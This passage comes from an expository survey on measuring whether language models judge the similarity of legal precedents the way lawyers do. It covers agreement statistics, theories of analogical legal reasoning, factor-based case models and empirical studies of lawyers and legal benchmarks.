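kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both pick the first-listed candidate half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement is no higher than chance.

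Kappa depends on how the researcher labels the answers. Suppose each of 20 triplets offers one candidate that shares a material fact and one that shares only the industry. The lawyer picks the material-fact candidate 18 times and the model picks it all 20 times, so they agree on 90% of the triplets. If the answers are labeled "first-listed" and "second-listed", and both the lawyer's and the model's answers split evenly between those labels, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If the labels are "material fact" and "industry", chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. The zero reflects a real limitation, because the model's choices didn't help predict which two triplets the lawyer would treat as exceptions.

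For rankings, Kendall's tau compares every pair of items:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a lawyer ranks four precedents for the implant dispute as bakery, toy maker, magazine, coatings, and a model ranks them bakery, coatings, toy maker, magazine. Of the six pairs, four are in the same order and two are reversed, so tau is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.33. The scale runs from −1 for a reversed list to 1 for an identical one. Every reversed pair has the same weight, so swapping the lawyer's top two precedents lowers the score as much as swapping the bottom two, although only the first swap changes which case is closest.

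These scores are hard to interpret without a noise ceiling, the best score a model could reach given how often lawyers disagree with each other. A model that agrees with lawyers on 75% of triplets is doing poorly if lawyers agree with each other on 95%, because it disagrees with a lawyer five times as often as another lawyer would. If lawyers agree with each other on only 75%, the model agrees with them as often as they do with each other.

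Whether it could do better depends on how the disagreement is distributed across triplets. If lawyers were unanimous on half the triplets and split evenly on the other half, any two would agree 75% of the time, and no model could agree with an individual lawyer more often than that. If instead about 85% of lawyers favoured one candidate on each triplet, two lawyers would again agree about 75% of the time, but a model that always gave the majority answer would agree with an individual lawyer about 85% of the time.

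Telling these situations apart requires having several lawyers answer the same triplets. Suresh and colleagues gave each of their 18 participants a different random set of 200, which covered more of the possible questions but left no simple way to calculate how reliable the answers were. Each lawyer should also answer some triplets more than once. In the experiment on altered photographs in *Estimation of perceptual scales*, three participants each answered 2,000 triplets three times without being told of the repetition. They contradicted themselves on 9% to 11% of the triplets.

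Legal experts still disagree with one another. In *LEXam* (2025), three experts with Swiss law degrees scored the same 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70, but a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily was only 0.49. Because the two statistics can differ this much on the same scores, the ceiling for a model's kappa should also be a kappa, calculated from the same lawyers' judgments of the same cases.

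## What the law counts as a relevant similarity

A lawyer who finds the implant dispute more similar to the bakery precedent than to the coatings precedent needs a standard that the word "similar" does not supply. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this objection in 1972 in "Seven Strictures on Similarity", also published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). He showed that counting shared properties does not supply the standard, because any two things share as many properties as any other two. He treated a property as the class of things that have it. Suppose the world contained only these three cases. The implant dispute and the bakery precedent would have two classes in common, the pair of them and the set of all three. The implant dispute and the coatings precedent would also have two in common. In a world of *n* things, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻²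 properties.

Most of those classes are artificial, and nobody would normally call them properties. But to exclude them, someone has to decide which properties matter, and that depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may notice a suitcase's shape and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about its destination. Specifying how two things are alike removes the ambiguity, but Goodman thought it also made similarity redundant. Saying that the implant and bakery cases are similar in giving all staff access just means that both owners gave all staff access.

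*Understanding Similarity*, by the psychologists Hahn and Chater (1998), accepts much of this objection. It treats similarity as a relation between a person's representations of two things, so a full theory has to explain how the person selects and weighs the features. The objection is useful for testing a language model. The facts alone don't settle which case is closer, so the model's answer depends on a standard it applies, and the test is an attempt to recover that standard. If the facts did settle it, the answer would reveal little about the model's concepts beyond whether it had read the facts correctly. Marking the answer right or wrong requires a further standard, which has to come from law.

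### Rules, perception and low-level principles

Legal theorists disagree about the source of that standard. In *Exemplary Reasoning*, Brewer (1996) argues that it is a rule the judge has to discover. A judge who is unsure how to classify a new case first proposes a rule that would sort the earlier decisions correctly. The judge then checks whether good reasons support the rule, adjusts the rule or the reasons if they clash, and applies the resulting rule to the new case. Brewer calls the first step abduction, meaning reasoning from a puzzling pattern to a hypothesis that would explain it.

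His example is *Mills v. Wyman*, in which a stranger nursed a man's gravely ill son. The father then promised to repay the stranger's expenses, but broke his promise. Some earlier judges had written that a moral obligation was enough to make a promise enforceable. The judge in *Mills* noticed that their cases all involved debts that had once been legally binding, such as a debt cancelled by bankruptcy. The father had never owed such a debt, so the court did not enforce his promise. He and the bankrupt both had a moral obligation to pay, and both promised without getting anything new in return. The old debt is a relevant difference between them only because of the court's narrower rule, under which a moral obligation is enough only if the debt was once legally binding.

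If a rule determines which similarities matter, a judge may not need the comparison. Alexander argues in *Bad Beginnings* (1996) that only two things can justify a legal decision: moral reasoning, or deduction from an authoritative rule. If the earlier court laid down a rule, the judge can apply it without looking for resemblances. If it did not, the judge should work out the morally best result. Analogy gets in the way of this because a judge reasoning by analogy has to keep the precedent even if it was a mistake, whereas a person reasoning morally can abandon a judgment about one example when it conflicts with a better principle.

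An example in *legal reasoning*, a set of Harvard teaching materials, helps the sceptics. Earlier courts have held that a train is inherently dangerous and a wagon is not, and a judge now has to classify the car. It is made of metal, like the train, but it has four wheels and is about as long as the wagon. Even these concrete comparisons depend on a principle, such as that vehicles which are harder to control need stricter regulation, because without one the judge has no reason to give the metal more weight than the wheels.

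Other theorists think that lawyers perceive the relevant similarity first and formulate a rule later, if at all. Alexander quotes Charles Fried, who described analogy as "the application of a trained, disciplined intuition". Brewer calls this position mystical, but it has a more ordinary version, in which training changes what people notice. Someone who has studied trade-secret law may notice the unrestricted access as soon as they read about the shared drive, much as a radiologist notices a shadow on a scan. Their knowledge of the law lets them see the similarity before they have stated any rule.

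A sceptic can answer that this knowledge is itself a rule, learned so thoroughly that the lawyer no longer recites it. Experiments on lawyers can partly test this. If the sceptic is right, lawyers should usually be able to state a rule that fits their choices. If they rely more on perception than on a rule, they may sort cases consistently but give reasons that don't match how they sorted them.

Cass Sunstein's position lies between these. On Alexander's account, judges find low-level principles in the precedents, specific enough for people to accept even when they disagree about justice or property in general. His illustration has the form of an anchored triplet. In one English case, a court let the finder of banknotes on a shop floor keep them. In another, the landowner got two gold rings found at the bottom of a pool. A court then had to decide who should get a brooch found in a window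 frame of a requisitioned house whose owner had never lived there, and it chose the finder. People with very different theories of property can agree that the brooch is more like the banknotes than like the rings.

Alexander objects that this account has judges simply grasp the principle, without explaining how. Sunstein later identified the same difficulty. In *Analogical Reasoning* (2021), he divides the process into five steps and says the crucial and most difficult one is finding a principle that explains why the law treated the earlier case as it did. Twenty years earlier, in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (2001), he had argued that computers could not reason by analogy because they could not identify such principles, though he limited this claim to the technology of the time.

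In *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, Sherwin (1999) argues that studying precedents gives judges more information, draws on the work of many other judges, corrects a tendency to discount earlier decisions, and keeps legal change gradual. Sherwin does not claim that analogy has any special rational force, and accepts that judges make mistakes whether or not they reason from precedents.

These positions lead to different expectations about a set of triplet answers. If Brewer is right, a researcher who studies some of a competent lawyer's answers should be able to write a rule that predicts the rest. On Sunstein's view, the answers should be consistent within a narrow field, such as lost property, but a principle that works there may fail elsewhere. If the answers come from trained perception, there may be no short rule, and the answers may be the best available description of the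 lawyer's standard.

### Factors and partial orders

HYPO, a computer program that Kevin Ashley developed to model legal argument in trade-secret law, avoids this dispute by fixing the list of relevant similarities in advance. It describes each case by "dimensions", which are typical sets of facts that strengthen or weaken one side. A dimension has a magnitude, so a case in which a company told fifty outsiders its secret is more extreme than one in which it told two.

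CATO, by Vincent Aleven and Ashley, uses factors that are either present or absent in a case. In the catalogue that Zhang and Ashley reproduce, 13 of the 26 factors favour the plaintiff, who owns the information, and 13 favour the defendant. The factors leave out differences such as the parties' industry but keep fine legal distinctions. For example, F16 means that someone could work out the information by taking the product apart, while F25 means that the defendant actually did. The implant company and the bakery chain share F19, the absence of security measures, but the coatings precedent's industry does not count towards similarity.

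HYPO orders precedents by how "on point" they are, meaning how far their dimensions overlap with those of the new case. One precedent is more on point than another if it shares with the new case all the dimensions that the other does, plus at least one more. Factors can be compared in the same way.

Suppose a valve maker sues a former business partner over a secret design. The partner had signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4), and the valve maker kept its drawings in a locked room (F6). But any engineer could learn the design by taking a valve apart (F16). There are three invented precedents.

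| Case | F4: defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | F6: owner took security measures | F16: product reveals the secret when taken apart | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve dispute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| Glaze precedent | Yes | Yes | No | Plaintiff |
| Hinge precedent | No | Yes | Yes | Defendant |
| Syrup precedent | No | Yes | No | Plaintiff |

The glaze precedent is more on point than the syrup precedent because it shares F4 and F6 with the valve dispute, while the syrup precedent shares only F6. The hinge precedent, which shares F6 and F16, is also more on point than the syrup precedent. Neither the glaze nor the hinge precedent is more on point than the other, because each shares a factor with the dispute that the other does not. This ordering is called a partial order because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

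Leaving two precedents unranked does not mean they are equally similar to the dispute. If they were, any further similarity between one of them and the dispute would put that one ahead. Suppose the glaze precedent and the valve dispute also shared F18, because in both the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's. The glaze precedent would then share three factors with the dispute and the hinge precedent only two, but the pair would still be unranked, because the hinge precedent would still share F16 with the dispute and the glaze precedent would not.

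Unranked pairs become more common as the new case gains factors. A new case with three factors can overlap with a precedent in eight ways, which form 28 pairs, 9 of which are unranked. The count rises to 55 of 120 pairs with four factors and 1,351 of 2,016, or about two-thirds, with six. Real precedents won't be spread evenly over the possible overlaps, so these shares are only a rough guide.

Factor overlap therefore gives no right answer to an anchored triplet that offers the glaze and hinge precedents. Neither choice is an error, so the triplet should not count towards a model's accuracy score. Lawyers can also disagree about it without being careless. The triplet is still worth asking because the choice can help reveal how a concept is structured. Someone who picks the glaze precedent, for example, probably gives more weight to the agreement than to the ease of taking the product apart.

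CATO's hierarchy can settle some of these pairs. It links factors to broader legal concerns, and those concerns to the issues a court has to decide. The nondisclosure agreement and the locked room both bear on whether the owner tried to keep the design secret, while the ease of taking the valve apart bears on whether others could get the design legitimately. Which precedent is more similar has no right answer until the question names an issue. If the issue is whether the valve company took reasonable steps, F16 is irrelevant. The glaze precedent is then closer, because it shares F4 and F6 while the hinge precedent shares only F6. The hinge precedent is closer if the issue is whether the design was legitimately available, since only F16 is relevant to that.

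The hierarchy also helps determine which differences matter. In the formal version by Zhang and colleagues, a difference counts as a distinction only if it makes the precedent less useful to the side that won it. The valve company's nondisclosure agreement is not a distinction, because the syrup company won without one and the agreement only strengthens the valve company's position. F16 is a distinction, because the syrup company did not have to overcome it. A method that just tallied differences would count both against the syrup precedent.

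Lawyers can then argue over how much a distinction matters. The valve company will want to distinguish the hinge precedent, which the defendant won, by pointing to the nondisclosure agreement. Its opponent can downplay the agreement by noting that the hinge company also tried to keep its design secret, with locks, and still lost. The valve company can emphasise it by noting that nobody had promised the hinge company confidentiality. Under the rules of Zhang and colleagues, the agreement is not a significant distinction because the opponent can downplay it. Many lawyers would disagree, perhaps because they would link the agreement to different concerns or give the promise more weight.

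When the researchers supplied the hierarchy and asked about one distinction at a time, the five reasoning models were right 65% to 92% of the time. They did far worse when they had to find the complete set of significant distinctions. Deliberation seems to help a good deal, since Qwen3's reasoning version scored 79% on single distinctions and its non-reasoning version scored 30%.

A fixed list of factors can omit a feature that later proves relevant, which Hahn and Chater call the "new feature problem". Inheritance law had no rule about heirs who murder the person they inherit from until a court refused to let one benefit. A list drawn up before that decision might well have left the murder out. Hahn and Chater also point out that the legal question is often how abstractly to describe a fact, and whoever codes a case into factors has already answered it. A model's answer that conflicts with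 the factors may be a mistake, or it may reflect something relevant that the list omits.

### Distances and weights

A lawyer may well think that the nondisclosure agreement matters more than how easily a valve can be taken apart, but HYPO has no numerical weights to record that opinion. Ashley and his colleague Edwina Rissland left them out deliberately, arguing that fixed weights close off promising arguments, that a factor's importance changes with the other facts, and that lawyers do not reason with numbers. A judge who justified a decision by a numerical score would attract suspicion.

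Hahn and Chater reply that finding relevant precedents is a separate task from deciding the case. They accept that a judge should not fix the weights before deciding, because fixing them would already decide the case. But a lawyer searching for precedents already treats some facts as more important than others, and people can use weights that they cannot report. If importance changes with context, that rules out only constant weights.

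Teitelbaum (2014), in *Analogical Legal Reasoning*, builds a complete model of precedent on weighted distances. It predicts the outcome of a new case as an average of past outcomes in which closer precedents count for more. The distance between the facts of two cases is

*d* = √(*w*₁ × (difference in fact 1)² + *w*₂ × (difference in fact 2)² + …)

where each *w* is the importance of a fact. Among courts of equal rank, a precedent's influence is *e*⁻ᵈ, so it falls off quickly as the distance grows.

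Suppose F4 has a weight of 4 and F16 a weight of 1. The glaze precedent differs from the valve dispute only in F16, so its distance is 1. The hinge precedent differs only in F4, so its distance is 2. The syrup precedent differs in both, so its distance is √5, or about 2.24. The three precedents have 60%, 22% and 18% of the total influence, respectively. If a win for the plaintiff counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the predicted outcome is 0.78, which favours the valve company. If the two weights are swapped, the hinge precedent becomes the closest and the prediction falls to 0.40.

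Teitelbaum fitted the model to US federal court decisions in maritime salvage cases, in which people who rescue ships or cargo claim a reward. The sequence of outcomes had the statistical pattern that the model predicts. Other processes can produce the same pattern, so the result makes the model plausible but doesn't establish that judges reason this way. He also found that lower-court decisions had less influence than equally similar higher-court ones. A similarity test should therefore leave out the name of the court, unless the researcher wants to measure deference to higher courts.

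A distance model gives an answer for every triplet except an exact tie. As with factor overlap, the glaze and hinge precedents are both closer to the valve dispute than the syrup precedent is, as long as all the weights are positive. The closer of the glaze and hinge precedents is the one that differs from the valve dispute in the factor with the lower weight. An AI model that judges similarity this way should give the same answer every time, even where factor overlap gives none.

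Distances also rule out certain combinations of answers. Suppose a model rates case A as closer to B than to C, B as closer to C than to A, and C as closer to A than to B. If distance is the same in both directions, these answers require AB to be shorter than AC, AC shorter than BC, and BC shorter than AB, which is impossible. Repeated answers of this kind would show that the model's choices don't come from a single set of distances.

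People's judgments do sometimes depend on direction. To compare butchers to surgeons is a compliment to butchers, but the reverse comparison insults surgeons. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a feature model that allows for this:

similarity of A to B = *a* × (shared features) − *b* × (features only A has) − *c* × (features only B has)

If *b* is larger than *c*, the distinctive features of the case under discussion reduce similarity more than those of the case it is compared with. Hahn and Chater note that the measured effects are fairly small, that distance models can accommodate them by letting weights vary with the direction of comparison, and that nobody had yet measured them for legal materials. Tversky also found that a feature's weight depends on the other items in the set. For example, being real doesn't distinguish ordinary mammals from one another, but it does distinguish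 them from a unicorn added to the set. Weights estimated from one collection of cases may therefore not apply to another.

### Precedents as priorities among reasons

Similarity plays very little part in the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent. When a court decides for one side, it implies that the reason it relied on takes priority over all the factors on the other side. A later court may decide either way, as long as its decision does not reverse a priority that earlier courts have established.

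The defendant won in the hinge precedent, so F16 outweighs F6. The glaze and syrup precedents don't help, because the plaintiffs in them had no opposing factors to overcome. In the valve dispute, F4 and F6 together oppose F16, and no court has decided which side of that comparison is stronger. The valve court can therefore decide for either side, even though two of the precedents are fairly close.

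In a fourth precedent, a clockmaker had disclosed its design to the defendant in negotiations (F1) and to several outsiders (F10), and anyone could learn the design by taking a clock apart (F16). The clockmaker had taken no notable security measures, but the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4), and the clockmaker won. F4 therefore outweighs F1, F10 and F16 combined. The valve company has both F4 and F6 on its side and only F16 against it. Its case is at least as strong as the clockmaker's on every factor and stronger on some, so the court has to decide in its favour. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument. In *Demystifying Legal Reasoning*, Alexander and Sherwin treat this constraint separately from constraint by similarity.

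The clock precedent controls the valve dispute but does not look much like it. The two differ in three factors, so if all factors have equal weight, the clock precedent is further from the dispute than any other precedent. Factor overlap does not rank the clock precedent against any of the others, because it shares F4 and F16 with the dispute but not F6. The three accounts therefore differ on which of two precedents is closer to the valve dispute or, for Horty, which one determines its result.

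| Account | Glaze or syrup? | Glaze or hinge? | Glaze or clock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor overlap (HYPO) | Glaze | No right answer | No right answer |
| Weighted distance | Glaze | Depends on the weights | Glaze, if all weights are equal |
| Priorities (Horty) | Neither | Neither | Clock |

A similarity test is unlikely to detect priorities of this kind, because they depend on who won, and the case summaries should leave that out. Without the outcome, nothing in the clock precedent shows that a nondisclosure agreement outweighed three opposing factors. *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* contrasts ordinary analogy, in which a person picks the most helpful earlier case from several candidates, with binding precedent, which requires a judge to follow a decision even if the judge disagrees with it. A triplet tests how a model picks between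 cases, so a model could choose the glaze precedent over the clock precedent every time and still follow the clock precedent correctly when asked to decide who wins.

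## How lawyers and law students judge which case is closest

In 1896, New York's highest court had to decide whether a steamboat was more like an inn or a train, a question much like an anchored triplet. A burglar had stolen a passenger's money from a stateroom on an overnight steamboat. Innkeepers were liable to their guests for such thefts, railway companies were not liable to passengers who slept in open berths, and no precedent dealt with steamboats. In the 2012 handbook chapter *Legal Reasoning*, Spellman and Schauer suspect that most people would say a steamboat is more like a train, but the court applied the law of inns. As Spellman and Schauer reconstruct the argument, a passenger can lock a stateroom, like a hotel room but unlike an open berth, and so has good reason to expect valuables to be safe there overnight.

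On their account, legal expertise means seeing past resemblances like the one between steamboats and trains. Few experiments bear on this, and many of the participants were students or tax professionals.

### Legal structure and surface detail

Marchant, Robinson and colleagues (1993), in *The Use of Analogy in Legal Argument*, asked 63 graduate students and 38 experienced professionals to solve a tax problem after analysing three decided tax cases. In the control group, all three cases were unrelated to the problem. In the other group, one case was unrelated, one shared only surface features with the problem, and one shared only its underlying structure. The researchers measured transfer, meaning how much people applied a decided case to the new problem. Both students and professionals relied heavily on the structural match and hardly at all on the surface match. If the same holds for trade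 secrets, both groups would use the bakery precedent in the implant dispute and ignore the coatings precedent.

The second study, with 146 students and 128 professionals, varied the outcomes of the earlier cases. Outcomes now affected how much participants relied on both the structural match and the surface match. Participants used the structural match more when its outcome agreed with the predicted result of the new problem. Marchant and colleagues conclude that in an adversarial field, practical aims override similarity.

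These studies measured only whether people used a precedent, not whether they considered it similar. Still, a lawyer who imagines advising the implant company may choose a different case as closest than one who imagines judging the dispute. A similarity test should therefore give the lawyers and the model the same role.

Experience can make it harder to transfer lessons from one case to another. *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991) compared introductory tax students with practitioners from multinational accounting firms. After reading one analogous case, both groups transferred only a little of it, at similar rates. The researchers then prompted people to process the case in a more useful way and gave them several analogous cases, which increased transfer among the students but reduced it among the practitioners. The drop came from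 the most experienced practitioners, who apparently fell back on a well-rehearsed rule once the materials had brought it to mind.

Magro and Nutter (2012), in *Evaluating the Strength of Evidence*, found the reverse. Their participants judged how relevant various tax authorities were to a client's situation, and the more experienced ones used analogy more. They were also more likely to consider an authority's source and relevance together, which makes sense because a high court's ruling adds little if it concerns a different question. Both results may be right. The 1991 participants had to solve a problem, which a practised rule can hinder, while Magro and Nutter's participants assessed authorities, which is closer to the task in a similarity test.

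### Readers who prefer one result

Braman and Nelson (2007), in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?*, tested whether people's policy views affect which precedents look similar to them. Participants read a mock newspaper article about a discrimination lawsuit that also described an earlier case cited as a precedent. The first experiment used undergraduates. The second used 96 undergraduates and 77 law students, according to Spellman and Schauer, and none of them knew how the new lawsuit had ended. The precedent varied between participants on two points that might be legally relevant.

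In both experiments, people were more likely to see the precedent as analogous if its outcome supported the result they favoured in the new dispute. Braman and Nelson had predicted that this bias would be strongest for moderately similar cases, and both experiments produced evidence for this. The prediction is plausible because it is hard to dismiss a nearly identical precedent or accept a wholly different one.

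Legal training changed how people saw the cases but did not appear to reduce the bias. The law students rated the precedent as less similar to the new case than the undergraduates did. Spellman and Schauer attribute this difference to the law students comparing the cases by legal categories and the undergraduates by everyday ones. In *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, the two scholars argue that training shapes a lawyer's first perception of similarity.

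The law students' lower ratings would cancel out in an anchored triplet, but the bias would matter whenever the two candidates had different outcomes. The owner won in the coatings precedent and lost in the bakery precedent, so a lawyer who thinks companies keep too much knowledge to themselves has a motive, unrelated to who had access, to pick the bakery precedent. Leaving out the outcomes weakens that motive but may not remove it, since a reader can often guess the outcome from facts such as a binder left on an open shelf.

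Practising lawyers may resist this bias better than students do. *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?* (2016) reports an experiment in which 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public interpreted statutes in politically charged disputes. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *They saw a statutory ambiguity*, group loyalties biased the public's decisions but not the judges'. The judges did split along cultural lines when asked about the risks of climate change and marijuana, so their resistance seems specific to legal work. Lawyers answered almost exactly as judges did, and law students fell between them and the public.

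But those participants interpreted statutes, while Braman and Nelson's compared cases, so the later study doesn't show that practitioners judge similarity without bias. It does give reason to doubt that law students can stand in for practitioners. Lawyers may also differ from other people because of who chooses to study law rather than because of what law school teaches them. Spellman and Schauer describe research by Schweizer and colleagues in which law students were more willing than laypeople to follow a rule to an unjust result, but third-year students were no more willing than first-year students.

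### What readers look at

A laboratory study of Chinese criminal cases examined both readers' judgments and what they paid attention to. In one example, a defendant used a stolen credit card. Under the applicable rules, a theft case is more relevant than a credit card fraud case, even though the fraud case looks like the obvious match.

The 72 participants included people specialising in criminal law, people specialising in other areas of law, and people with no legal background. For each new case, participants judged how relevant four candidate cases were, highlighted the text they had relied on, and gave reasons.

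People without legal training made more mistakes and found the task harder. Yet they agreed with each other more than some of the trained readers did, because they made the same mistakes. Criminal lawyers and other lawyers were about equally accurate, but the other lawyers disagreed more among themselves. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a group is right, since a group of laypeople could all mistakenly choose the fraud case.

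The instructions told participants to judge relevance by the key legal elements of a case and, more specifically, its key circumstances. All the groups rated the elements as more important than the circumstances, but that partly reflects the instructions. The additional reasons participants gave are more informative. The most common was the criminal charge, which lawyers from other fields used more than criminal lawyers did, probably because criminal lawyers could compare finer details. Lawyers from other fields and people without legal training had trouble stating the issue in dispute. A triplet that names the issue may therefore help a lawyer from another field much more than a specialist, and that alone could raise agreement between the two.

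The researchers compared highlights with the overlap coefficient:

overlap = words both readers highlighted ÷ words highlighted by whichever reader marked fewer

If one reader marks 40 words, another marks 100, and they have 30 in common, the overlap is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Untrained readers' markings overlapped less than lawyers' did on the new case. On the candidate cases, the three groups were about equally consistent, perhaps because a reader who already has the new case in mind mostly looks for matching details.

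Attention was heaviest in the first 30% of a candidate case, declined through the middle, and rose again near the end, where the court explains its decision. Readers without legal training focused more than lawyers did on descriptions of the parties and the procedural history, including earlier convictions, and marked fewer of the concrete circumstances.

These patterns come from full court documents. A test that uses short summaries of the facts omits the court's explanation, which lawyers highlighted heavily, so their choices on the test may be less expert than they would be in practice. Including the explanation would not fix the test, because it would show them which facts mattered.

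The researchers also compared the highlights with the words that BERT, an early language model, weighted most heavily. BERT's weights resembled the highlights of people without legal training more than those of lawyers. This is weak evidence about the models of 2026, because BERT is tiny compared with them and a model's internal weights are only loosely comparable to a reader's highlights.

### Court level, date and other signs of usefulness

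Lawyers searching for authority also care about factors unrelated to the facts. Wiggers, Verberne and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration of Domain Relevance by Legal Professionals in Information Retrieval Systems*, showed 43 Dutch legal professionals eleven pairs of search results and asked which result in each pair should rank higher. The researchers chose pairs in which each result had a different advantage. For example, one might be more recent, while the other came from a higher court.

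When participants explained their choices in their own words, they mentioned whether the title or summary seemed to fit the query (154 times), the type of document (68), its level of detail (59), its date (56) and the level of the court (42). A reason that people rarely mentioned may still have decided a choice. The search results included statutes and commentary as well as cases, and participants had no dispute to resolve. Even so, a lawyer who sees dates and court names in a similarity test may well judge which precedent would be more useful to cite rather than which is more similar.

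A precedent can also be too close to be useful. In *What Scores Miss*, a legal expert graded the output of a search tool that scores passages by textual similarity. The highest-scoring results often repeated the input word for word instead of offering a real analogy. The researchers warn that a judge could mistake such a passage for independent support when it may come from the judge's own earlier writing.

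The Dutch professionals often disagreed. The average split was 31 to 12, the most lopsided was 40 to 3, and the closest was 23 to 20. With the average split, two participants picked at random would agree only 59% of the time. Wiggers and colleagues found no significant difference between the reasons given by practitioners, scholars and information specialists, but with only six scholars, the study could easily have missed a difference. The comparison also covered only people's reasons, not their choices.

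### What the disagreement means

Lawyers may disagree because some were careless or because the law leaves the question open. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the core of a legal concept, where it clearly applies, from its penumbra, where its application is uncertain. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but competent lawyers could disagree about skateboards.

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) applies Hart's distinction between core and penumbra to 1,015 pairs, each made up of a passage from a French court decision and an article of law. Two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether the passage relied on the article without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs (kappa 0.33). A third lawyer decided the other 339, which the researchers suggest may lie in the penumbra.

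That is probably true of some of them. But one annotator answered "yes" to 67% of the pairs and the other to 50%, so they had to disagree on at least 17% of the pairs, which is about half of all their disagreements. The second annotator may simply have wanted stronger evidence before saying "yes". Such a difference in strictness would largely cancel out in an anchored triplet. Many of the disputed pairs also depended on whether a passage stated facts or applied law, so clearer instructions might have settled some of them.

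Agreement was even lower in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), where annotators judged whether one sentence preserved the legal meaning of another. They agreed 26% of the time, and their Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two people, was 0.10, barely above chance. The researchers do not consider this a problem, because legal meaning depends on interpretation. That conclusion needs more evidence, since people who misunderstood the scale or answered at random would produce a similar number.

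Asking the same lawyers again some weeks later would help to distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose one lawyer picks the glaze precedent for the valve dispute both times, and another picks the hinge precedent both times. They probably weigh the facts differently, and carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreement. If both lawyers change their minds between sittings, the precedents are probably too evenly matched for either lawyer to choose between them reliably.

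The lawyers' ordering is a distribution of answers that can shift with the specialisms, roles and political views of the lawyers a researcher recruits. Using only the majority answer for each triplet raises the noise ceiling but discards those differences.

A model can match the majority without matching any individual lawyer. Suppose three lawyers answer the same three triplets, and each departs from the majority once, on a different triplet. Any two lawyers agree on only one triplet. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with each lawyer on two, so it fits the group better than any member does, even though no lawyer gave the same set of answers.

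In *LEXam*, three Swiss experts and a panel of language models scored 50 exam answers. The researchers set aside one expert at a time and checked whether that expert or the panel scored each answer closer to the other two experts. The panel was closer than the first expert on 36 answers, the second on 34 and the third on 37. This does not show that the panel is better at judging legal answers, because combining several scores evens out individual quirks and tends to give a result near the middle, close to most people's scores.

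Majority answers can even be inconsistent when every lawyer is consistent, as in the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose three lawyers rank precedents by their similarity to the implant dispute:

| | Closest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer | Bakery | Toy maker | Coatings |
| Second lawyer | Toy maker | Coatings | Bakery |
| Third lawyer | Coatings | Bakery | Toy maker |

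Two of the three lawyers put the bakery precedent ahead of the toy maker's, two put the toy maker's ahead of the coatings precedent, and two put the coatings precedent ahead of the bakery's. A model that matched all three majorities would appear to have no single standard of similarity, although each lawyer has one. To find out whether a model's choices resemble those of a real lawyer, a researcher has to compare them with each lawyer's answers separately.

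No published study appears to have given practising lawyers and current language models the same triplets of precedents. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), built with Stanford Law School and the legal AI company Harvey, contains 1,530 comparisons by practising attorneys, but the attorneys judged which of two pieces of legal work was better, not which cases were most similar. They also scored the work against written criteria. Snorkel AI reports that the comparisons recovered the order of quality more reliably than the scores did.

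That is encouraging for triplets, which also involve a comparison. But the researchers knew the order in advance, because they had prompted a model to produce work at three levels of quality. The glaze and hinge precedents have no such order, so researchers studying precedents would have to judge lawyers' answers by whether they stay the same over time and whether other lawyers agree.

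## Legal benchmarks that record expert similarity labels

Xiao and colleagues collected 8,964 anchored triplets of real court cases for CAIL2019-SCM, part of a Chinese legal AI competition. Each triplet contains the facts of three disputes over private loans, and its label records whether legal professionals found case B or case C more similar to case A. The labels in other, larger legal datasets record relevance, citations or shared keywords instead of judgments of similarity.

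### The private-loan triplets

Xiao and colleagues began by annotating nine elements of each case: whether the lender and borrower were people, companies or other bodies, the type of guarantee, the purpose of the loan, the lending intention, how the parties set the interest, the rate, how the lender delivered the money, how the borrower repaid it, and the form of the agreement. Each element has a short list of options. The interest rate, for example, can be up to 24%, between 24% and 36%, or above 36%.

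They then looked for similar cases using the number of shared elements and tf-idf, a score that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. At least three legal professionals annotated each of the resulting triplets "to reach an agreement".

Suppose in case A one person lent another money for a business at 30% interest, and a friend guaranteed the loan. Case B is the same except that nobody guaranteed the loan. Case C has a guarantor, but the interest was 20%. C is closer to A if the dispute is over whether the friend has to pay, while B is closer if it is over the interest. The task doesn't name an issue, so an annotator has to guess one or go by a general impression.

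The published results are modest and not entirely consistent. Xiao and colleagues trained three standard neural networks as baselines, which got 67% to 70% of the test triplets right. The best competing team scored 72.66% according to the table, but 71.88% according to the abstract. The winner's lead over the baseline is about 20 points in the text, but 3 to 5 points in the table. The larger figure would fit if "baseline" meant guessing.

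Every system in the table also did better on the test set than on the validation set, a separate batch of 1,500 triplets. The strongest baseline rose from 62.3% to 69.5%, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance with this many triplets, so the test set must be easier. The winning team led that baseline by 7.8 points on the validation set and 3.1 on the test set, so the measured progress also depends on which triplets a researcher uses.

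### What preselection and consensus hide

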